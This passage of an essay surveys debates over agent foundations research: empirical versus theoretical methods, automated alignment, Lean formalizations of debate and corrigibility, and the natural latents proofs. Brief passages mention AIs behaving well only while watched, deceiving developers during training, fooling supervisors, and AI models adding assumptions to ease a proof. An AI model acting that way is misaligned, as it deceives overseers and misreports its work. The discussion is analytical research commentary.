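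The anonymous commenter answered that these ideas succeeded only because scientists then compared them with experiments, corrected them and discarded some. That is fair for relativity and heredity, but it fits logic badly, since nobody confirmed Frege's system by experiment. The examples do support the claim that people can find the right concepts for a science by thinking, sometimes long before they can run an experiment. They are less helpful for deciding whether a particular concept of something physical, such as a real AI agent, is right.

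Much depends on which science the study of agency resembles, and physics may be a poor guide. The commenter quoted an old remark by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that sociologists who study happiness and investors who study start-ups can make progress by trial and observation, while someone who looks for elegant equations may spend a long time on unjustified simplifications. Ngo later joined the discussion and said he had changed his mind dramatically. He now thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

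Mateusz Bagiński, who was largely sympathetic to Altair, suggested that agency might resemble the complex systems that researchers understand partly by proof and partly by simulation. In such systems, observation can show theorists what to explain. For instance, biologists found that an animal's metabolic rate rises more slowly than its body mass, a regularity called Kleiber's law. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived it from properties of the networks that carry resources through the body. Bagiński considers the form that a theory of agents will take an open question.

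### String theory and some possible tests

Nate Showell compared agent foundations with string theory, the attempt to explain elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings. Critics complain that string theory's distinctive predictions concern energies far beyond the reach of any experiment. Showell thinks agent foundations researchers similarly shield their work from testing by studying idealized superintelligent systems. They use humans and existing AIs mainly as examples to fit their models to, and the models don't make testable predictions about either.

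Altair called this a misconception. In Altair's view, the field aims for a general theory of agency that would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and most of its leading researchers don't work by reasoning about idealized superintelligences. Showell replied that he had meant the field's method, not its goal, and asked to see the predictions.

Cole Wyeth offered an example involving Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction. Like AIXI, it favours sequences that short programs can produce. Wyeth had predicted that large language models would be reasonably good at this kind of prediction without special training, and they apparently are. Wyeth also cited work by Peter Bloem in which first training a model on a similar task made it better at predicting text. This at least shows that ideas from the field can suggest experiments. But Wyeth called the connection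 very loose, and a model that predicts well need not have goals.

In 2026 another critic, who had lectured on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo, proposed more direct tests. If a theory applies to every agent, researchers should be able to test whether Google's Gemini updates its beliefs as an infra-Bayesian reasoner would, or whether ChatGPT uses logical induction, MIRI's theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty. The critic complained that in most existing attempts, researchers just ask a model what it would choose in some puzzle, which doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency. A negative result would also be useful, since it could show why the mathematics doesn't carry over to real systems.

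### What experiments can miss

Defenders of theory reply that experiments on today's AI may be about the wrong thing. Both sides use the old joke about the man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. The anonymous commenter is tempted to think that theorists make this mistake when they study tidy models. One defender of agent foundations thinks experimenters make it when they study weak AIs because those are the ones available.

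*‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* contains a parable about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. The scheme's spokesperson points out that everyone who invested got back 144% after two years, and urges people to ignore theoretical worries about the founder's hidden motives and finances. But to expect the same return next time, investors must assume that the future will resemble the past. Good behaviour by weak AIs supports a prediction about powerful ones only if we make a similar assumption.

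Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it had the chance, but he doesn't think this makes experiments useless. People often draw conclusions about situations they haven't observed. If you have known Bob for years, you can be confident that he wouldn't stab you if you handed him a butcher knife, even if you have never handed him one. A critic has to explain why this particular change of situation matters.

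The parable gives such a reason for Ponzi schemes, because anyone who knows how they work knows that the money must run out. For AIs, the reason might be that they behave well only while they think they are being watched. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously but expects experiments to help with it. In both cases people disagree about how the system works, and they need some theory, though not necessarily a theorem, to decide which past observations are relevant.

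### Is "more empirical grounding" a real compromise?

In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of posts from June 2026, Fernand0 rejects the compromise of making agent foundations somewhat more empirical. The series defines agent foundations as the attempt to understand agency without relying on observation. If this is possible, Fernand0 argues, the field will one day consist of self-contained concepts and proofs, so it needs no empirical grounding. If it isn't possible, there is no such field, and the experiments belong to whatever research remains once people drop the name.

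The post *Bunk in AF* (AF is short for agent foundations) explains why the compromise nevertheless attracts people. Many would agree that the field contains some bunk, and that some of the bunk would be more valuable with more empirical grounding. Fernand0 imagines two people who accept both statements for incompatible reasons. Alice believes in a non-empirical science of agency. She expects a young field to produce failures, and thinks some of them would make decent empirical research if nobody called them agent foundations. Bob thinks the whole field is a mistake and wants to rescue its valuable parts by making them empirical. Neither concludes that the field itself needs more experiments.

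The argument is useful against vague agreement, but much of its persuasiveness comes from how agent foundations is defined. If the field excludes observation by definition, observation can't improve it. Building computers is also not part of the pure theory of computation, but people still have reasons to find out which parts of that theory matter for the computers they build. Fernand0 accepts that identifying the parts of agent foundations worth pursuing could be valuable, and only insists that this work would fall outside the field.

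So the anonymous commenter's objection remains, under another name. A funder wants to know whether the theory will help with real AI systems, and cares little which field the answer comes from. No one knows yet whether Alice or Bob is right, and although future textbooks may settle it, people have to judge today's papers without them.

### Judging by argument

Carlsmith sorts research by whether people can check it with a clear score, with the methods of ordinary science, or mainly by argument. He credits the good record of ordinary science to experiments that repeatedly test ideas against the world and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Fields are harder to judge where these are weak. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to settle disputes that don't lead to testable predictions.

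Mathematics and experiment give little help in judging conceptual research, as Carlsmith defines it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. Questions in futurism often have a right answer that later events will reveal, but judges don't have it when they assess the work. The definition doesn't depend on how difficult the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't class it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions.

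Carlsmith puts some alignment research close to philosophy for the same reason. His examples include early proposals for supervising AIs that know more than their supervisors, and a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that tries to formalize reasoning under logical uncertainty. The Garrabrant paper makes sense as an example if the question is whether its formalization captures good reasoning, because a referee can approve every proof without settling that. Otherwise it would be an odd choice, since it belongs to a line of work full of theorems and Carlsmith counts proof among the methods that make research easy to judge.

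Work can start as conceptual research and later become ordinary science. Researchers once discussed mostly in theory whether an AI might behave well during training in order to deceive its developers. As AIs became more capable, researchers found ways to test parts of the idea. But people may have to rely on conceptual work before anyone can test it.

One reader objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgement. The reader had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed, and found figures of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both figures. The reader's explanation was that one experiment had instead measured how quickly the chemicals leave the gap between the cells. Carlsmith replied that coming up with this explanation takes conceptual thinking,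 but that scientists could probably test it once somebody had suggested it.

The reader's answer raises a harder problem. A person can usually check an AI's report that an analysis lacks an important idea, but can't check a report that nothing is missing. Human referees face the same difficulty with a formal definition of agency, since a single case that the definition gets wrong is enough to show a flaw, while failing to find one proves little.

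### Tasks that people judge badly

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute consider what happens when AIs do much of the alignment research. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Proving a theorem is one of their examples of a crisp task. Recognizing a bus in a picture is fuzzy because it is hard to specify exactly what makes something look like a bus, even though people can reliably tell whether an answer is right.

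The researchers worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but if alignment researchers wrongly conclude that an AI is safe, a developer may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

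Carlsmith may be too optimistic about experimental alignment research, because the institute's researchers find that the experiments themselves require fuzzy judgements. Researchers can't safely test a dangerous AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in a test, and have to decide how much they can infer from the result about what they care about.

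They must also combine the evidence. If ten papers each suggest that an AI isn't pursuing a hidden goal, but all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption about how AIs behave, together they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent results would. A safety assessment can go badly wrong this way even if no single paper contains an error.

This makes it harder to avoid philosophical argument by running experiments or proving theorems. The researchers also count steering a body of research as a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Someone has to decide which directions are worth pursuing, and for a theorist this includes choosing which theorem to try to prove.

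Training AIs to do such tasks could make matters worse. If people reward an AI for research they approve of, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they don't notice. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about humans who write proofs to impress.

The case for philosophical argument is that someone has to judge whether the concepts are right, and often no better method is available. Carlsmith thinks it provides some signal, and notes that philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about its conclusions. But its record is poor compared with that of science, and disagreements in philosophy, ethics and politics can last for centuries. Another reader of his essay suggested that this is because philosophers usually can't do what scientists with a better theory can, which is to keep gathering more direct evidence until the doubters give in. Philosophers with bad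 ideas can therefore keep their standing and hire others who share them. This is a particular concern for a field with only a few small groups.

### The comparison with continental philosophy

In June 2026 Ian Sperber, who had recently begun studying agent foundations, wrote that it sometimes felt uncannily like studying continental philosophy. His main comparison is with the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who expressed parts of his theory in graphs and algebra-like symbols. Readers could enjoy working out what the symbols meant, like a puzzle, and feel clever afterwards. Sperber sees little in them that would help predict how minds work.

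Sperber complains that agent foundations researchers often argue through a series of metaphors, so that readers can't easily find the assumptions behind a conclusion. Sperber also thinks they sometimes turn a useful metaphor into mathematics too soon. Andrew Critch, for example, introduced the idea of a boundary partly through an employee who does or doesn't keep work separate from private life. Sperber liked this idea. Critch later formalized boundaries with a version of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that accounts for all the statistical dependence between a system and its surroundings. Sperber feared that this gave false precision to something inherently approximate.

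A reader replied that these complaints conflict, since one is that the field has too little rigour and another is that it has too much. The reader thought analytic philosophy, the tradition that relies most on logic, would be a better comparison if the problem is formalism detached from reality, while continental philosophy would do if the problem is vagueness. One comparison, in this reader's view, can't easily support both charges. Another reader objected that much of the field doesn't fit the description at all, and named Kosoy and ARC among the counterexamples. Sperber defended the comparison, arguing that analytic philosophers usually work from explicit concepts and assumptions, and advised alignment theorists to state theirs, ideally as axioms.

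The reply is a fair criticism of the analogy, but both complaints can be true of the same work. A Markov blanket has an exact definition, but the claim that it captures what the employee keeps between work and home rests on an analogy, and a more exact definition doesn't strengthen that analogy.

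## Whether a correct proof says anything about real AI systems

The difference between a Markov blanket and an employee's private life is an example of the formalization gap. No proof can close this gap, because a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms, not that the definitions match the world.

If Lean has checked a proof, any remaining mistake is almost certainly in the definitions, the statement of the theorem or the axioms. Lean accepts any statement that a user declares as an axiom, without requiring a proof. It also doesn't check whether names match their ordinary meanings. A programmer can call a whole number "trust", and Lean will correctly check proofs that treat it as a whole number.

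### A theorem about a mistaken judge

In August 2026 Gunnar Zarncke, a longtime member of the LessWrong community, published an overview of open problems in alignment, with several of them formalized in Lean. Zarncke tried to reduce each problem to a statement that is either true or false, and an AI model, Fable, wrote the Lean code. The overview's worked example is debate, a method proposed by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge.

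Zarncke's version is a small game in which one debater defends a claim and the other attacks it. The claim consists of simple facts joined by "and", "or" and "not". In a standard game of this sort, the attacker of "A and B" chooses which half to dispute, the defender of "A or B" chooses which half to defend, and the debaters swap roles when they reach a "not". They continue until they reach a single fact, which the judge rules on.

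According to one theorem, if the judge is right about the facts and both debaters play as well as possible, the defender wins exactly when the claim is true. If "A and B" is false, at least one half is false, and the attacker can pick it. If both halves are true, neither choice helps the attacker. The same reasoning works for "or" with the roles reversed. The Lean proof has one short line for each way of building a claim.

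Another theorem states that the defender wins for a particular false claim and a particular mistaken judge. Lean proves it by computing the outcome. The simplest such example would be a claim consisting of one false fact that the judge believes.

Zarncke's post described this result more broadly, as showing that one error by the judge flips the outcome. That isn't true in general. If A and B are both true and the judge wrongly rejects A, the defender of "A or B" can choose B and still win. A reader who had gone through the code objected that Zarncke had proved only something trivial, that the judge and the verdict are both wrong in one example. The reader also pointed out that this game does not appear in Irving's paper, and that a judge who can rule on every fact could quickly evaluate the whole claim alone. Debate is interesting because it might help a judge who can't do that.

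The reader had a more serious complaint about a theorem whose name suggested that debate can find the truth even when the judge has lost the ability to correct the AIs. The theorem contained only trivial inequalities between integers. It is easy to invent a similar theorem by defining "debate finds the truth" to mean that one number is greater than zero and "correction still works" to mean that another is, then setting the numbers to 1 and 0. Lean will confirm that debate can find the truth while correction fails, but the proof depends only on the numbers and would be equally valid if the names referred to something unrelated to AI.

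The reader was also suspicious of how often the AI had used the word "axiom". Zarncke links the open problems through propositions called bridges and declares these bridges as axioms. The bridge for corrigibility states that any system whose correction channel has integrity also preserves the process by which people correct it. Corrigibility researchers would want an argument for that statement, but it is a premise in the Lean code.

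Zarncke called the criticisms fair. He agreed that the name of the integer theorem was misleading and that the example of the mistaken judge should not have appeared as a general theorem about certification. Zarncke also accepted that the result about good judges only restates the rules of the finite game, and that the code takes Irving's results from the literature without deriving them.

But Zarncke maintained that even one trivial counterexample refutes the claim that debate certifies the truth regardless of what the judge believes. The proofs about the debate game use no axioms. The bridges are stated as axioms because they are hypotheses for other people to check. Zarncke asked the reader to suggest a better way to present them.

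Zarncke is right about the logic, and an assumption listed as an axiom is easier to challenge than one hidden in prose. But the counterexample refutes the claim that debate works with any judge, which hardly anyone believes. It would be more useful to know whether the bridges are true of real systems and real judges, and the Lean proofs provide no evidence about that. The reader thought that propositions that captured open problems in alignment could be important even before anyone proved them, but doubted, based on the debate example, that Zarncke's method would produce them.

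### How Turing's definition earned its place

If proofs can't show that a definition is right, and experiments aren't available, people need another way to judge it. The most encouraging precedent is the definition of computation. Before the 1930s, mathematicians had only an informal idea of a mechanical procedure, such as long division. Then three precise definitions appeared within a few years. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for building functions by substitution. Kurt Gödel, developing an idea of Jacques Herbrand's, used recursive functions, which are defined by equations that can use the function's own earlier values. Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

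By 1937 Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that all three definitions pick out exactly the same functions. This was strong evidence that they had found something real, since three such different approaches would be unlikely to make the same mistake. The claim that the definitions match the informal idea is called the Church–Turing thesis, and nobody can prove it in the same way, because the informal idea is not mathematical.

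Agreement between definitions did not persuade everyone on its own. Gödel reportedly found Church's proposal unsatisfactory, and changed his mind after Turing analysed what a person can do when calculating with pencil and paper. Such a person can tell apart only finitely many symbols, look at only a few at once and be in only finitely many states of mind. This argument is about the informal concept of calculation, and it seems to have supported the formal definition in a way that the equivalence theorems could not.

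Altair relies on this precedent in *Agent foundations*. Computation does not depend on what a computer is made of, so once people had a definition that captured it, they could make progress on important questions without checking their work against reality. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have found the theory, because nothing in his experience would have pointed him towards computing machines. But Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have found it without transistors, if they had needed it to save the world. Altair adds that people invented programming languages that could express any computation before they built computers that could run any computation, and that they have worked out much of the theory of quantum computing ahead of the machines.

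Altair also wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers doubted this. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether some mechanical procedure could decide every statement of formal logic. Turing showed that none could, and to do so he had to define exactly what counts as a procedure. He therefore needed his definition to answer a question that someone else had already asked. A definition of agency would be more convincing if it also settled a question that predated it.

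The anonymous commenter who pressed Altair for experiments also rejected the comparison between agency and computation. The commenter argued that computation might be an exception among intuitive ideas in having a short and elegant formal version, and cited the AI researcher Conor Leahy for others that nobody has formalized nicely. Whether agency is like computation is the point in dispute, so it can't be assumed. Nobody in the discussion pointed to an equivalence for agency like the one that Church, Kleene and Turing proved for computation. The commenter added that even in computer science, people need practical experience to learn when a theorem is useful. For example, an algorithm can be fast by the theory's definition and still take too long for anyone to run.

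In 2018, Richard Ngo criticized the wider assumption that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory, which he called "realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact definition that physicists can apply to any object. Fitness is also a real and useful concept, but it depends on so many details of an organism's body and surroundings that no short formula gives it. If rationality is more like fitness, a precise theory of ideal agents may leave out most of what determines how a real agent behaves.

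Ngo has since changed his mind about this criticism too. He now endorses something very close to realism about rationality, though he would have to reread his old essay to know how close. This makes the criticism less useful as an appeal to authority, but the question it raised is still open, and a new definition of agency can't settle it just by being precise.

### A definition with a theorem behind it

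A theorem can sometimes support a definition directly, by showing that nothing else would do a particular job. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make such an argument about concepts in *Natural Latents*. A latent variable is a quantity in someone's model that they don't observe directly but use to explain what they do observe. For example, the temperature of a gas helps explain how its molecules move.

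Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice might be a human and Bob an AI. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. All she knows about his latent is that it accounts for everything the two observations have in common.

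Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can have this guarantee if and only if her latent meets two conditions. They call such a latent natural.

- **Mediation:** once you know the latent, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. You could estimate it accurately from either of two small regions that are far apart. Once you know it, observing the molecules in one region gives you almost no further information about those in the other.

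The proof is short. If Alice's latent is natural, the information that determines it is present in both observations. Bob's latent must capture everything the observations share, so it determines hers. For the converse, Bob could choose X₁ as his latent, because being told X₁ again teaches someone who knows it nothing more about X₂. He could also choose X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so she must be able to work out her latent from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

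The theorems still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. In one of *Natural Latents*'s examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results will almost always match unless the coin's probability of heads is within about 0.03 of 0.5. Knowing the second batch of flips therefore leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, where one bit is the uncertainty in a single fair toss.

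This is better support than most definitions in the field have, because anyone who accepts the task has to accept the conditions. But the task includes assumptions about the world. Alice and Bob must agree on their predictions and on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Many distributions have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell think concepts often converge in practice, since babies learn words from a few examples and researchers find recognizable human concepts inside neural networks. But current networks learn largely from text and pictures that people made, so they might share our concepts because they share our data, and the theorems would be true whether or not that is the reason.

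### A proof that failed, and its replacement

The later history of natural latents is a good test of how well the field checks its mathematics. Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent deterministic if it can be worked out from one observation. They also use a weaker kind, called stochastic, which only requires that once you know one observation, the other adds no information about the latent.

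A reader gave a homely example. Suppose the temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goosebumps. Once you have looked at the mirror, your skin tells you almost nothing more about the temperature, but you still don't know exactly what the temperature is. The deterministic latent here would be something coarser, roughly whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. (As another reader noticed, this works only if goosebumps appear in about the same range.)

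In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that whenever two variables have a stochastic natural latent with a small error, they also have a coarser, deterministic one whose error is not much larger, perhaps two or three times as large. Deterministic latents are simpler to work with, and if the conjecture were true, researchers could use them without losing generality.

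On 22 August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced that they had proved it themselves, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where "∃" means "there exists". They closed the bounty and expected the result to be foundational for nearly all their later work on the subject. The proof depended on a lemma they had published a day earlier, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The lemma stated that if you discard the value of a latent and draw a new one at random using only X₂, the redundancy error becomes at most nine times as large.

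The proof of the lemma scales all the errors down towards zero, then uses an approximation that is accurate only when two distributions are nearly the same, in the sense that the ratio of their probabilities is close to 1. The scaling doesn't guarantee this. For example, dividing probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 by a thousand makes the difference between them tiny, but one is still twice the other.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake in October. They were studying the proof as a project at Dovetail and hoped to improve the factor of nine. After about 20 hours, they had a numerical example in which the error grew more than tenfold. One of them was so sure this was a rounding error that he spent a full day looking for it in the code. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar examples and dismissed them as rounding errors too. Gillen and Harwood recalculated with much greater precision,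 and the example still held. They and Lorell then found cases in which the error grows without limit, so no larger number could replace the nine.

Wentworth and Lorell accepted the correction within days and posted their repair attempts as they worked. At one point they estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory, but the damage turned out to be smaller. Their theorems about Alice and Bob still held because they don't need the lemma. *Natural Latents* had used the failed proof only to claim that it lost no generality by using deterministic latents, and they added a note to the paper that this question was open again.

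At the end of October Lorell proved a version of the lemma with a different measure of error, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The original measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how much worse predictions are on average when they use the wrong distribution for events that follow the right one. The new measure compares each distribution with the average of the two, so swapping them doesn't change the result. With this measure, each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the original errors.

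But Lorell was not sure that researchers should adopt the new measure, and wanted a better reason to prefer it than that it made the proof work. One reader argued that people should choose a measure for its meaning, and that the older one has a clear meaning when one distribution is true and the other is someone's model. Lorell's lemma is correct but might be about the wrong kind of error, so the formalization gap can appear partway through a calculation.

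The conjecture itself remained unresolved for most of another year. In January 2026, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen described several failed approaches in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. They had nearly proved the case where each observation is like a single fair coin toss. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent's error was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one, which persuaded them that the conjecture was true. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle it in a year or two.

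Finding a proof took seven months. Lorell published one in Lean on 11 August 2026, after about a month of experiments with frontier AI models. It shows that for any two variables with finitely many possible values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. That guarantee is much weaker than a factor of two or three, and Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose because it was unsuitable for human readers. Others, also using AI, reduced the constant to 698 and later to 96, and extended the result to more than two variables. Another contributor showed that the best possible constant is at least 1.948. The conjecture was therefore true, as the numerical searches had suggested, but their estimate of the constant was slightly wrong.

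### When an AI writes the proof

If Wentworth and Lorell had written the 2025 lemma in Lean, it would have rejected the faulty step. The proof was public for nearly two months before two people found the error, and they found it only because they were trying to improve the result. This is a strong argument for machine-checked proofs in a field with so few referees.

Readers of the 2026 proof worried about a different kind of mistake, that the AI had proved something other than the conjecture. One had seen AI models add assumptions to make their task easier. But this reader had also written a Lean version of the conjecture without AI before Lorell's post appeared, and connected Lorell's proof to it. The proof therefore held for versions of the conjecture that two people had coded independently. Zarncke's theorem about debate and correction had no such check, because an AI wrote both the definitions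 and the proofs, and there was no agreed statement to compare them with.

Nobody yet seems to have learned much from the proof about why the conjecture is true. Lorell hopes a simpler proof will show why, and one researcher promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant. Another, who had put a lot of AI effort into the problem, did not think it was especially important to the wider study of natural abstractions, the concepts that different minds should converge on. A year earlier, Wentworth and Lorell had expected the result to support nearly everything that followed. People who know the theorem well still disagree about how much it matters, even though it is now as certain as anything in the field.

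Mathematicians have had similar experiences on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, contains new results on ten open problems. OpenAI's model found them using computation that would cost customers about $2,000 in total, then formalized each argument in Lean. The computer scientist Henry Yuen complained in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that one of the papers introduces its main technical idea deep in the text without drawing attention to it, and that the Lean proof gave him no understanding. The same month, Anthropic's Claude wrote a paper of nearly 100 pages on a long-standing question in geometry, showing that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was poorly written. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture,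 about how sharply waves can focus, and had a Lean version the next day.

When AI can produce proofs this easily, a hard theorem is weaker evidence of a researcher's insight, and choosing the right thing to prove matters more. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only barrier to a result is that nobody has asked a model the right question. According to Anthropic (2026), the creators of First Proof, a test of AI models on research mathematics, similarly say that most modern research consists of working out what the question is. In a conversation that OpenAI (2026) summarized, the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen said that AI can help a great deal with problems that have strong verification, but that choosing goals still depends on human judgement.

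Alignment theorists can't easily train an AI to make this choice. A developer can reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, but Ruthenis asks in *All of Thane Ruthenis's Comments + Replies* what the reward would be for finding a framework that is useful in practice, as probability theory is.

Easily produced proofs can still help people reject bad definitions. After Lorell's post, one reader wanted a stronger version of the conjecture, in which the deterministic latent must do at least as well on mediation as the stochastic one. Claude Opus 5 produced a counterexample, and the reader agreed that the stronger version was false and started on a weaker one. Theorists could likewise use AI to derive the consequences of a definition of agency, as Matolcsi did by hand for infra-Bayesian physicalism, and drop the definition if a consequence is absurd. AI could also look for equivalences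 between definitions that people proposed for different reasons, like the equivalences that supported Turing's definition. This would not show that a real AI system fits any of the definitions, but it could leave fewer of them to test.

In agent foundations, people were using AI for little of this at the start of 2026. *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?* asked in March what current models could do for the field, and one reply was that, apart from a few uses, they were still mostly an improved search engine. By October, *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a project that Ngo mentored on how people end up in bad situations by failing to coordinate with their future selves, was reporting substantial AI assistance with the mathematics. Lorell's proof is the clearest success so far, but the AI had an unusual advantage because Wentworth and Lorell had published an exact statement of the conjecture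 16 months earlier, and other researchers had spent much of that time trying to disprove it.

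## Whether the field agrees on which problems to solve

Lorell's proof settled the conjecture about natural latents because Wentworth and Lorell had stated it precisely. A target problem is most useful when its statement is fixed, researchers can recognize a solution, and enough of them agree that a solution would matter.

The Millennium Prize Problems meet these conditions well. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven problems, including the Poincaré conjecture and the question of whether P equals NP. A proof of either answer would settle P versus NP, whatever its author believed. Under the institute's rules, a solution has to be published and then win general acceptance over at least two years. The Yang–Mills problem, which asks mathematicians to build a rigorous version of a theory that physicists already use, leaves some definitions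 open. But its official description sets minimum requirements for the construction, so a referee would know what to check.

### Four lists of alignment problems

Alignment researchers have drawn up many lists of open problems of their own. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote MIRI's agent foundations agenda in 2014. It covers how to design a reliable agent, how to keep the agent correctable when its designers make mistakes, and how to specify what people value.

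"Embedded Agency" (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, starts from the fact that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. AIXI, by contrast, is like a person playing a video game, who is outside the game and far more complicated than anything in it. The paper divides the resulting puzzles into four subjects: decision theory, world-models, delegation to other agents, and the alignment of an agent's own parts. Most of the field's "fundamental confusions" listed in LessWrong's *Agent foundations* index still come from Demski and Garrabrant's work.

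Two newer lists cover alignment more broadly. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 13 problems and counts the research agendas that address each one. It draws on a 2023 list by a researcher who writes as davidad. Zarncke's August 2026 overview lists 11 problems and splits two of them into parts.

| Subject | MIRI agenda, 2014 | "Embedded Agency", 2018 | "Orthodox" list, 2025 | Zarncke, 2026 |
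|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling a world that contains the agent | Realistic world-models | Embedded world-models | None | Embedded agency |
| Reasoning with too little computing power | Logical uncertainty | Part of embedded world-models | None | None |
| Choosing actions | Decision theory | Decision theory | None | Acausal coordination |
| Trusting a successor | Vingean reflection | Part of robust delegation | None | Tiling; successor gaming |
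| Accepting correction | Corrigibility | Part of robust delegation | Corrigibility is anti-natural (6 agendas) | Corrigibility |
| Specifying human values | Value specification | Part of robust delegation | Value is fragile (24 agendas) | Value learning |
| Unintended goals | None | Subsystem alignment | Goals misgeneralize (29 agendas) | Inner alignment |

All four lists include human values and correction. They differ most in their coverage of how an agent should reason, which takes up much of the two MIRI lists but has no entry of its own on the "orthodox" one. That list instead includes some political problems, such as the risk that somebody else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first. The overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the same small organization produced both of the older lists and Zarncke set out to collect problems the field had already named.

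The number of agendas per problem varies greatly. On the 2025 list, 26 agendas address the worry that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, the second-highest count after goals that misgeneralize. Only one addresses the worry that any action drastic enough to prevent a catastrophe might need dangerous AI, and none addresses the worry that the plan for such an action would be too complicated for people to check. Researchers can study misgeneralization and deception in existing models, which probably explains some of the difference. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes the list as "noncanonical" and as one view of the field.

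Most entries on the four lists are not precise enough for anyone to solve. "Decision theory" is the name of a subject. "Value is fragile" is a claim about why alignment is hard, and no single result would remove it from the list. Corrigibility and tiling (the problem of how an agent can trust a successor it can't fully verify) are more precise because theorists have proved results about formal versions of them. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is even more precise, but it isn't on any of the lists.

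Zarncke states his propositions as claims someone could prove, but their main terms still need definitions. One proposition is, roughly, that if outsiders certify that people's way of revising their values has survived, people will still be able to correct the AI. Mathematicians couldn't start on this until someone had defined a way of revising values. The list also changed. Zarncke first presented extrapolated volition, the idea of giving an AI the values people would have if they knew more, as a separate route that might bypass five other problems. Within about two weeks, after feedback from readers, he no longer saw it that way.

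Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a question makes sense. One researcher asked colleagues online for their lists of unsolved alignment problems. A theorist's first question was what mathematical language is right for describing modules and boundaries. A reader objected that the question was ill-posed, because many mathematical languages can describe boundaries. Another respondent passed on a list that was mostly about existing language models, with questions such as how to stop a model's English from drifting in meaning when developers train it to do something else.

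### Why probability theory fails on a digit of π

Logical uncertainty is the best example of a problem on these lists that people have since at least partly solved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) introduce it in *Logical Induction* with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. You might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you might know that the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have worked out the digit. The second case is logical uncertainty, which you can resolve just by thinking, whereas you have to look at the coin to resolve the first.

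Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow doubt about the digit. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. In logic, a provable statement follows from any statement. So if the 87,653rd digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument gives 7 a probability of 0. Any statement that somebody could prove or refute must therefore have a probability of 0 or 1.

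One of Open Philanthropy's advisers pointed out that some ways of assigning probabilities to statements don't have this consequence. Soares agreed and gave the example of naming one variable "φ" and another "not φ" and letting the two vary independently. But then the names are only labels, and the probabilities won't help anyone reason about φ. A useful method has to respect logical relationships to some extent, but not perfectly.

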